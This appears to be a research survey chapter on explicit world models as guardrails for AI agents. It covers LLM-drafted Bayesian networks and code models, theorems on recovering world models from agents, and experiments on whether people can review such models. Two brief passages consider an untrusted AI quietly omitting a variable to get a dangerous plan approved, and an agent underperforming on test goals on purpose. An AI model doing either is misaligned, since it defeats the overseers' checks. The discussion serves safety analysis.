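The defenders' best argument is that the assessments are useful even if the final number is wrong. Software can list every minimal combination of failures that leads to core damage, and engineers can read the most probable ones and fix the weakest point. The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 drew attention to small leaks and operator errors, both of which played a part at Three Mile Island four years later. Finding weak points requires the model to rank the listed dangers roughly correctly, but a guardrail that compares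 a risk with a fixed threshold requires the total to be right, including the risk from dangers nobody listed.

### What fast feedback can correct

Checking that total by waiting for accidents would be impractical. After *n* reactor-years without an accident, statisticians can be 95% confident only that the frequency is below about 3 / *n* per reactor-year. Confirming a frequency below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 accident-free reactor-years, or about 750 years for 400 reactors.

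Engineers get faster feedback from near misses, which they call precursors. *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021) covers precursor analysis, in which the analyst enters the failures that actually happened into the model and calculates how close the plant came to core damage. In the invented reactor, losing grid power and one generator would raise the probability of core damage to 0.1% if the generators failed independently, and to 0.34% with the common cause. Operators can also test the generators regularly. If the second one fails in 7% of the tests in which the first one fails, instead of 2%, they have evidence of a common cause long before any accident. But ordinary tests would not reveal the flood risk, because the equipment works normally until the water arrives.

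With printers, even causes missing from the model show up quickly. If a user tries every suggested repair and the printer still doesn't work, the fault is probably outside the model or the user has made a mistake. If this happens in 50 of 1,000 sessions, the company knows that about 5% of its cases fall into the "other problem" category before anyone has identified the problems. It can correct that category's probability and ask a technician to investigate. This works only if the company records the sessions in which every repair failed. Ottosen mentions reports of successful repairs, which can improve the probabilities of known causes but can't reveal a missing one.

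An AI agent that takes a million actions a day could pass 300,000 actions within hours. If none of them did any visible harm, that would be good evidence that immediately noticeable harm is rare with its guardrail in place, as long as the agent's tasks stayed similar. The count would not include harm that takes months to appear. The actions may also not be independent, because copies of one agent can all make the same mistake.

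## World models written by or extracted from AI systems

Most of the explicit models described so far took people a lot of work to build. Nathwani and Heckerman spent about 85 hours on Pathfinder's network, and the disease lists behind QMR-DT took more than 20 person-years. Language models can now draft such a model quickly, as a Bayesian network or a program. Researchers have also proved that, under certain conditions, anyone who can question a capable agent closely enough can reconstruct a model of its world from its choices. If these methods work, a hospital could have an explicit model for almost every kind of decision, but the models meant to keep AI systems safe would then come from AI systems.

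### Probabilities and arrows from a language model

In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar, Venable and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can replace the expert who supplies a Bayesian network's probabilities. They took 80 published networks from fields such as medicine, finance and engineering, kept the graphs and removed the probabilities. For each missing probability, they described the variables to a language model and asked a question such as how likely lung cancer is in a smoker. They scaled the answers so that the probabilities of the alternative outcomes in each case added up to 1, then measured how much each resulting network differed from the published one.

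Most of the models came closer than a weak baseline, a network that treats all outcomes as equally likely. GPT-4o did best overall. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 did worse than their ordinary counterparts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on networks with probabilities near 0 or 1 and worst on the most uncertain networks, which suggests overconfidence. Overconfidence is worrying here because Pathfinder's accuracy depended most on its extreme probabilities. These models are old, and newer ones may do better.

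The estimates were more useful when combined with real data. Nafar and colleagues treated each estimate as if it came from a few imaginary samples and then added real ones, as the hospital did with its specialist's estimate of the allergy rate. Across the 80 networks, GPT-4o's estimates plus three samples did better than 30 samples alone. With 10,000 samples, the data alone did best. The researchers also used networks to classify real cases from nine datasets. On one of them, records of votes in the US Congress, GPT-4o's probabilities alone scored 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, far below the 0.52 for random guessing. Adding just ten real examples raised the score to 0.85.

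The test on the 80 networks measures agreement with earlier modellers, who may have been wrong. Nafar and colleagues say they can't rule out that the language models saw the published networks in training. They also warn that beating a uniform guess doesn't make the estimates good enough for medicine or industrial safety. The models did not consistently beat the simple baselines on a network for predicting industrial dust explosions.

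Language models can also propose which variables in a Bayesian network depend directly on which others. In *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025), one method reproduced two small medical networks, Asia and Cancer, exactly. Asia has been a standard teaching example since 1988, so the model may have memorized it. The results on larger networks are more interesting, because algorithms that use only data get worse quickly as networks grow. A second method gave the best result on six of nine datasets. *Can LLMs Assist Expert Elicitation for Probabilistic Causal Modeling?* (2025) used a language model in place of experts on sleep and health, and compared its network with ones from statistical algorithms. That comparison doesn't show whether a human expert would have done better.

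### A video game in 4,000 lines of Python

Many situations are too varied for a fixed graph, so other researchers have language models write the world model as a program. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), this is appealing because the language model writes the code once, then an ordinary computer runs it with reproducible results, and people can inspect every step. One system in the survey turns the written rules of a game into a Python program that a planner can search.

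*PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) modelled Montezuma's Revenge without any written rules to start from. In this Atari game, the player climbs ladders and avoids skulls to reach a key. Separate software turned each screen image into a list of objects with positions and speeds. A language model then received short stretches of a demonstration that lasted less than a minute and never scored a point. It wrote hundreds of small programs, each for a single rule, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies".

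Each small program makes a definite prediction. The system turns this into probabilities by giving most of the weight to the predicted value and a little to every alternative. It then multiplies the programs' probabilities together:

P(next state) ∝ ∏ᵢ Pᵢ(next state)^θᵢ

The exponent θᵢ says how much to trust program i, and the system chooses these exponents to fit the recorded play. Suppose one program gives an 80% chance that the player moves left and a 20% chance that the player stands still, while another gives the reverse (the numbers are invented). If the first has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 0.5, the two products are

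move left: 0.8² × 0.2^0.5 ≈ 0.286
stand still: 0.2² × 0.8^0.5 ≈ 0.036

so the combined probability of moving left is 0.286 / 0.322, or about 89%. The system deletes programs whose weights end up close to zero. A planner uses the remaining ones to imagine the results of different action sequences and picks the sequence with the highest expected reward. As the agent plays, the system records what actually happens, has the language model write more programs and fits the weights again.

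*Mind-Studio* (2026) revises its world models more directly. It replays recorded games through the program, shows the language model up to 20 wrong predictions and asks it for a patch. This process runs for at most three rounds.

The PoE-World agent reached the key after at most 3,000 steps of play, while a standard reinforcement-learning method never scored in 20 million steps. The agent did less well at Pong, losing by 12 points on average, while the reinforcement-learning method won by 17 after its 20 million steps.

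PoE-World's finished model of Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines of code. WorldCoder, an earlier system, produced fewer than 100 lines for the same game and left out basic physics, so the player could fly. Its models also tended to include things that don't exist in the game, such as the ability to fire bullets. On random new frames, PoE-World predicted the next state exactly 31% of the time and WorldCoder 10%. PoE-World was therefore wrong about something in most frames, though its model could still be good enough to plan with.

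### Running a simulated coffee shop

Buying an oven always costs a business money, but it may or may not bring in customers. *CASSANDRA* (Lymperopoulos, Rajasekharan and colleagues, 2026) used code to model certain effects like the first and a Bayesian network to model uncertain ones like the second. GPT-4.1-mini drafted both from the description of a coffee-shop simulator.

A search program then changed the arrows at random to find a graph that fitted recorded data better. It also favored graphs with few arrows and graphs that the language model rated as consistent with the simulator's description. The first draft had no arrows to or from the milk supply. The search found a link that the description didn't mention, from customer satisfaction to the number of customers on the same day. It also added a false link between the coffee and milk supplies.

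The researchers compared four versions of the graph by giving each to the same planner, which ran the shop for 50 days:

| Graph | Average final budget |
|---|---|
| Drafted by the language model, improved with data | 9,951 |
| No arrows between the uncertain variables | 4,853 |
| Random, improved with data | 1,670 |
| Random chain of arrows | 988 |

The graph learned from the data without the language model's draft was worse than a graph with no arrows. This is good evidence that the language model contributed useful knowledge about how shops work.

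However, Lymperopoulos and colleagues used neural networks in place of probability tables, so their model is only partly explicit. A shop manager could see that satisfaction affects the number of customers, but couldn't look up by how much.

### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that is good at a wide enough range of tasks must contain a world model.

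The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities of moving between them. The agent always sees the current state, never acts at random, and can get from any state to any other. People can give it goals made up of several sub-goals. For every goal with up to n sub-goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Its choices then determine every transition probability P with an error of at most

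|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

where P̂ is the estimate.

The proof uses bets. For example, suppose a robot pushes a stiff door that opens on 30% of pushes. A questioner gives the robot a goal it can achieve in either of two ways: press a red button and then open the door at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and then open it more than k times. A competent robot chooses the likelier option. It presses blue when k is 10 and, as k increases, switches to red at 30. The estimated chance that a push opens the door is then (30 − 0.5) / 100, or 29.5%. The questioner needs to see only which button the robot presses first, not its weights.

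A goal with 100 pushes has 201 sub-goals. If δ is 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the estimate for the door is within about five percentage points of the truth.

The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the true probability is one in 1,000, the same goals guarantee only an error of at most 0.33 percentage points, so the estimate could be zero or more than four times the true value. To guarantee an estimate within 10% of the true value, the questioner would need goals with about 222,000 sub-goals. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent may perform well without having learned some rare transitions, but those are often the ones a guardrail needs.

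The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is also a problem for safety, because it is false wherever an action can cause irreversible harm, such as a patient's death.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random world with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell from 0.171 for agents with the least training and short goals to 0.031 for those with the most training and long goals. The procedure worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals. But the agents had learned an explicit model and planned with it from the start, so the test shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. The claim about other kinds of agent still rests on the proof.

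### The cost of extraction

The questioner has to repeat the bets for every combination of state, action and next state. Nayebi (2026) notes in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the number of test goals grows in proportion to n × |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. The 20-state world has 2,000 combinations. With 100 possible values of k for each combination, the questioner needs 200,000 questions, or about 14,000 if each question halves the remaining range.

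A world described by thirty yes-or-no variables has over a billion states, so each action has more than 10¹⁸ possible pairs of current and next states. A Bayesian network over the same variables may need only 240 entries, but the procedure cannot discover which arrows are missing. Extracting a model of a hospital this way would therefore require knowing most of its structure beforehand.

Extensions of the theorem relax some assumptions, usually by adding other conditions or weakening the guarantee. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) covers agents that act partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. For deterministic agents, it shows that simpler goals are enough and that the error shrinks faster as goals get longer. Nayebi requires only good performance on average, but the guaranteed upper bound on the average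 error then never falls below the agent's average shortfall, however long the goals are. Even perfect transition probabilities would not settle counterfactual questions, such as whether a particular patient would have been free of pain without the disease.

The two papers appear to disagree about agents that see only part of the world because they consider different kinds of goals. Cifuentes extends the theorem to these agents, while Nayebi says that good performance does not generally reveal the hidden transitions. Cifuentes states goals in terms of the true states, including ones the agent can't see, and accepts that an agent might then achieve a goal without knowing it. The paper adds that an agent with goals about its observations wouldn't need to know the underlying world. Real agents are closer to this second case, since they can be trained and tested only on what somebody can observe.

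In an earlier, related theorem, Richens and Everitt (2024, *Robust agents learn causal world models*) proved that an agent that keeps performing well under many different interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the model may miss weak causal links. The theorem covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, so it applies to a program that diagnoses patients but not to one that treats them.

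The recovered model includes only variables that affect the agent's objective. If a hospital rewards an agent for shortening stays, and harm to patients after they go home doesn't affect that reward, the agent can be perfectly robust without modelling the harm. A guardrail built from the recovered model would also leave it out.

### Who checks a model that an AI system wrote?

In all these tests, the researchers could compare the result with a reference, such as a published network or a simulator. A hospital has no correct model of its patients to use as a reference. The largest cases tested were networks of a few dozen variables, an Atari game and small simulated businesses.

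People also chose the variables. The published networks already had their variables, and the coffee-shop simulator came with a description. Piriyakulkij and colleagues had to adapt the object-detection software by hand for each game, which kept them from testing more games. AI has made it much easier to fill in tables, draw arrows and write rules, but these experiments provide little evidence about whether it can decide what to include in a model of an unfamiliar situation.

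In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested automatic checks on AI-written models. A person describes the variables, actions and rules in plain language and lists conditions that must always hold, such as that a queue can't have fewer than zero patients. A language model then writes the program. The system accepts the program if it runs and satisfies the conditions in a set of trial cases. The system can also use a second language model to criticise the program.

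On three small simulated worlds, one of them a triage queue, the programs that passed the checks predicted all 24 test runs of 20 steps exactly. When a language model predicted each step itself, it got none of the 24 runs completely right. But when a weak language model with three billion parameters wrote the programs, the checks accepted all of them, although none followed the rules correctly in every case it had to distinguish. Schwoebel and colleagues say that the checks establish consistency with the listed conditions, not correctness. A program that left out the second drug would also pass unless someone had listed a condition about it.

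Omissions from a world model matter more if people don't trust the system that wrote it. A system trying to get a dangerous plan approved could leave out one variable without writing anything false, and a reviewer couldn't tell this from an accidental omission. Tools that search a model for odd consequences, like those ARIA is funding, are better at finding a wrong rule than a missing one.

### When the author and the agent make the same mistake

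The AI system that writes the world model may also have the same gaps in its knowledge as the agent. In *Mind-Studio*, the same Qwen model by default wrote the world model and did most of the planning. Lymperopoulos and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini both to draw the graph and to judge whether it was plausible. Using one model for both jobs is sensible for winning games but risky for a guardrail. If a system that prescribes drugs has never learned of an interaction, the world model it writes will omit that interaction, and the guardrail will approve the unsafe prescription.

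Suppose, for illustration, that the agent and the author each miss one interaction in ten. If their mistakes are independent, only one interaction in 100 is missed by both. If their mistakes always coincide, both miss the same one in ten, and the guardrail doesn't protect against any of them. None of the studies described here measured how often author and agent are wrong together, so they can't show where in this range a real pair would fall.

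Nafar and colleagues found that Claude gave the best probabilities for engineering networks, Gemini for business and GPT-4o for medicine, which is a little indirect evidence that different developers' models don't make identical mistakes. An agent would therefore probably share fewer mistakes with a world model written by another developer's AI. This wouldn't help with an interaction that no medical journal has reported, since all these models learn largely from what people have written. Measurements are a more independent source, and the coffee-shop data revealed a link that the language model had missed.

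A world model extracted from the agent itself directly reproduces the agent's errors. Richens and colleagues suggest that extraction could supply the accurate world model that some safety methods need, because the extracted model becomes more accurate as agents become more capable. This is an advantage in fields that people know less about than the agent does. But if the agent wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together, the extracted model will contain the same belief.

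Extraction is more promising for catching an agent that proposes an action it expects to cause harm. But the agent still has to choose as well as it can on the test goals. If it deliberately chooses badly, it no longer meets the theorem's assumption of competence, and the error bound doesn't apply.

### Can held-out data reveal a missing variable?

Models from any source are usually tested on how well they predict data not used to build them. This test can expose a missing arrow between recorded variables, but it is much less likely to expose a variable that nobody recorded.

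The hospital's model without the second drug, once fitted to past records, gives every patient with a negative allergy test the average risk of about 0.5%. The held-out records will have the same average, so the model will look well calibrated. Adding the second drug to the model would change the estimated risk to 10% for some patients and 0.32% for the others, but it would not make yes-or-no forecasts more accurate, because both models would predict "no harm" for everyone and be right 99.5% of the time. To see the difference, someone would have to look separately at patients on the second drug, which requires a record of who takes it.

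Average accuracy can also hide faults in a model that includes the right variables. When Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested their model of Montezuma's Revenge without the rules that exclude physically impossible scenes, accuracy on new frames fell only from 31% to 30%, but successful plans fell from five to two in nine attempts. On a modified version of the game, accuracy stayed at 43% while successes fell from four to two. Nine attempts are too few to establish the size of the effect, but planners rely on long chains of predictions, which single-step tests don't examine.

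An agent's behaviour might hint that the explicit model lacks a variable, even when the agent's predictions don't. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that aren't told which of several environments they are in. It proves that if two environments look the same at some point but require different actions there, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have something in its memory that distinguishes them. So if an agent consistently treats two groups of patients differently, gets good results with both, and the explicit model can't tell the groups apart, the model probably lacks a variable. Investigators would still have to work out which one, because the theorem doesn't show that people could recognise the distinction in the agent's memory as a second drug.

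## Experiments on whether people can check an explicit model

If an AI system writes the hospital's world model, someone has to decide whether to trust it. Experts had trouble checking both the Pathfinder graph and the spinal network. Controlled experiments show more clearly how well people do this kind of checking. Most tested members of the public or programmers on small problems with known answers, so the researchers could count the mistakes.

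### Apartment prices with a visible formula

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, nearly all with the help of a simple formula. One version had two inputs, adding $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and another had eight. Some participants saw the formula, while others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same either way, so any difference in people's answers came from what they were shown.

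People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary apartments, where following the formula would have made them more accurate, they followed it no more closely than the other participants did.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, for which the formula's price was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't (p = 0.003 among 1,250 participants, and p < 0.001 in a repeat with 750 others). The researchers suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

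In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the price more, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. A hospital could use a similar warning for unusual patients, though it could respond only to information the hospital records.

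The visible formula did help the researchers themselves, who used it to notice how much a bathroom added to the predicted price and to work out which apartments the model would misprice. Specialists who have time to study a model may therefore find faults that users miss when they see it beside every decision. The participants were also members of the public, who knew much less about apartments than a pharmacist knows about drugs.

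### Two coins and a light bulb

A Bayesian network is harder to read than a price formula, because evidence about one cause can change the probability of another. Suppose two people toss fair coins in separate rooms, and a light comes on if at least one coin lands heads. The light has a 75% chance of coming on, and it always does if the first coin lands heads. Once the light is on,

P(first coin heads | light on) = 0.5 / 0.75 ≈ 0.67

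Then someone reports that the second coin landed heads. That fully accounts for the light, so the probability that the first coin landed heads falls back to 0.5. This pattern, in which confirming one cause of an effect makes another less probable, is called explaining away.

Experiments suggest that common sense agrees poorly with probability theory on explaining away, although *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) presents it as a point where the two agree. In *Explaining away*, Liefgreen, Tešić and Lagnado (2018) gave 197 people coin puzzles of this kind, with the network both described in words and drawn as a graph. With fair coins, people's estimates should have fallen by 17 percentage points, but on average they hardly moved. Most of these people had probably never raised their estimates, since only 6% correctly answered that the light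 made heads more likely for both coins. Another group, whose coins landed heads 20% and 10% of the time, should have lowered their estimates for the first coin by 51 points, from 71% to 20%, but lowered them by only 14 on average.

The same pattern appears in medical networks. If a patient is harmed, learning that they took a second, dangerous drug should make an allergy less likely. A doctor who finds this odd might change a model that was already right.

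People also misread missing arrows. Suppose an infection causes both fever and a rash, with no arrow between the two symptoms. In the model, a doctor who already knows about the infection learns nothing more about the fever from seeing the rash. *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning* reports that even when people knew the state of the common cause, they judged one effect more likely when the other was present. Someone who reads graphs this way will find it hard to tell whether a missing arrow is a mistake. People do better in the simplest case. In each of Liefgreen and colleagues' groups, between 81% and 100% of people recognised that one coin toss doesn't affect another.

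Some of the disagreement with the models may be sensible. Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, suggest that people explain away less when they assume that the causes strengthen each other, which drugs can do but coins can't. A doctor who rejects the answer from a noisy-OR network may be reasoning badly, or may have noticed an interaction that the formula can't express.

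### Building a network instead of reading one

People do much better when they build a network themselves and let software do the calculations. BARD, a system developed in a project led by Monash University in Australia with funding from the American intelligence community, guides small groups through building a network. Members first work alone on each step, such as choosing variables or drawing arrows between them. They then see one another's work without names attached and revise their own.

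*Individuals vs. BARD* (Korb, Nyberg and colleagues, 2020) randomly assigned 256 people to work either in BARD teams of six to nine or alone with ordinary office software. Over five weeks, both groups solved problems that contained common traps in reasoning about probability. Markers gave points for correct probabilities and for explaining them.

| Problem | Maximum score | Individuals' average | BARD teams' average |
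|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking and Cancer | 13 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 1 | 18 | 4.1 | 8.4 |
| Kernel Error, part 2 | 16 | 2.8 | 9.8 |
| Cyberattack, part 1 | 22 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| Cyberattack, part 2 | 16 | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The teams' advantage was very large, between 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard deviation of the individuals' scores. It was greatest on Kernel Error, a problem about explaining away. However, the comparison mixes the effect of the networks with the effects of working in a team and of BARD's report template, which reminded users what to include. About half of the participants dropped out.

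*Widening Access to Bayesian Problem Solving* (Cruz, Connor Desai and colleagues, 2020) tested a version of BARD without the teamwork on 59 people. Those who built networks earned 48% of the marks for the questions in the problems, compared with 20% for those given only general advice on probability. The network builders also had up to three and a half hours to train, compared with an hour and a half for the others, but this probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

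This is good evidence that explicit models help people draw correct conclusions from what they already know. Korb and colleagues compare the software to a calculator, which gives the right answer if people enter the right numbers. But in these experiments the problems gave people the probabilities, and nobody had to find a fault in a finished model.

Korb and colleagues summarise an earlier BARD experiment that came closer to that task. Participants drew a graph, looked at graphs that other people had drawn for the same problem, and then revised their own, which improved by 0.5 to 1.3 standard deviations. A hospital might therefore learn more by asking two pharmacists to draw their own graphs and compare them with the AI system's graph than by asking them to approve it.

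### Reviewing specifications

A guardrail also needs a safety specification that people have checked. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) found 25 papers that claimed specifications in formal logic are interpretable, and none that had tested the claim on people.

They then ran their own test with 62 people, some of them experts in formal methods. Each participant saw the map for a game of capture the flag and a set of logical rules for a robot team's movements. Participants had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some could lose, or no plan could obey them all. They were right 45% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. They usually recognised rules that guaranteed a win, but more often than not missed that a permitted plan could lose. Seeing the rules as formulas, English text or a decision tree made no significant difference. People familiar with formal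 methods did somewhat better but tended to be overconfident.

Programmers have a similar bias towards accepting what they see. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 Python programmers saw short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a line of code that tests whether the function's result is correct. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the faulty ones, and were about equally confident in judging both.

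Programmers did worst on a faulty assertion about a function that was meant to return the items two lists have in common, without duplicates. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the function should return a single 1. The assertion gave two 1s as the correct result, and only 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. More experienced programmers were no better at the task overall.

Suppose an AI system writes 100 assertions and 10 are faulty. At these rates, reviewers approve about 67 of the 90 correct assertions and 5 of the 10 faulty ones, so about 7% of the approved assertions are still faulty. They also reject about 23 correct ones.

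An expert with more time can do better. For *AuXSpec* (2026), a researcher experienced in the proof language Lean compared 300 formal problems, part by part, with their descriptions in English. Attempts to prove theorems about the same problems served as a second check. The reviewer found 12 faulty problems, and the proof attempts exposed five, three of which the reviewer had also found. In the nine cases that only the reviewer caught, a theorem with the wrong statement had been proved, so no proof checker would have detected the fault.

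The overlap gives a rough idea of how many errors both checks missed. The reviewer caught three of the five errors that the proof attempts exposed, or 60%. If the reviewer caught 60% of all the errors, the 12 that the reviewer found imply a total of about 20, and both checks missed about six. The numbers are too small for a reliable estimate, and the calculation assumes that the two checks miss errors independently.

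Even reference specifications, which researchers use to grade AI systems, seem to contain many errors. An AI audit in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) flagged 80 of 161 at least once, though some of these may be false alarms. Some errors come from how Lean subtracts natural numbers. The result is never below zero, so 3 − 5 gives 0, and a wrong specification can look right to a reader who expects ordinary arithmetic.

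There is much less evidence about people reviewing world models that AI systems wrote. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) reports that 134 of 135 AI-written models of games passed an automatic check of their form, but only 28 matched the reference exactly. The language models tended to add structure that the games didn't have, such as an extra level of bidding, and most left relevant things out when modeling open-ended situations. The researchers hadn't finished their human checks. For *C²DLM* (2025), people judged a sample of 50 AI-written causal graphs and scored the ones they could read at 93% for accuracy. They had no answer key, so we can't tell how many mistakes they missed.

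### Tools for reviewers

One proposal is to show people only the parts of a network that matter for the decision. *Finding, Scoring and Explaining Arguments in Bayesian Networks* (2021) calls large networks "daunting" and describes software that picks out the chains of evidence leading to a conclusion. For the hospital's patient, the software might report that the negative test makes an allergy less likely, which lowers the risk of harm. In *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments*, Sevilla, Babakov and colleagues (2024) tested such explanations on a medical network, and users rated them significantly more useful than those from an existing method.

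A high rating doesn't mean that people will catch more errors. Kaufman and Murali added English explanations to some of their assertions and found no overall improvement. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made programmers less accurate than complete explanations did, and more confident than no explanation did. A tool that shortens explanations has to leave things out, so it could easily have the same effect.

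Counterexamples seem more promising, because a single losing path proves that a set of rules is faulty, but they didn't clearly help in a follow-up to the capture-the-flag study. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) required people to draw three winning paths to call the rules valid, or one losing path to call them invalid. People in this group were right 66% of the time, compared with 67% for a group that also had software to check that their paths obeyed the rules, and 62% for a control group that drew no paths. The differences weren't significant, but the groups were small, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if someone gave up on drawing a path and guessed.

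Seeing three paths that win doesn't rule out one that loses, and people may not look very hard for it. In a study by Kaufman and Murali, ten programmers talked through their reasoning, and they mostly used counterexamples to confirm a suspicion they already had. It may work better to have software search for counterexamples, as some of the tools that ARIA is funding do. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes automatic tests that alter a program's correct outputs and check whether the specification rejects them. These tests showed that a specification experts had labelled "strong" was incomplete. This is evidence that software can find errors people miss, but it doesn't show that people make better decisions after seeing the results.

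Other tools have even less evidence behind them. *EconCSLib* (2026) displays each mathematical statement from a paper beside its Lean version and an AI system's translation back into ordinary notation, so that reviewers can compare them. It still describes this comparison as its main bottleneck. None of these experiments tested a sensitivity display, which would point a pharmacist to the probabilities that could change the decision. The procedure of Coupé and colleagues identifies such probabilities during elicitation.

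The most direct way to test any of these tools is to plant an error and count how many people find it. *Modern Software Engineering with Verification Agents* (2026) describes a draft experiment that has not yet been run, which includes a specification with one deliberately wrong clause to catch readers who answer from memory. A hospital could test its world model the same way by deleting the second drug and asking pharmacists to review what is left.
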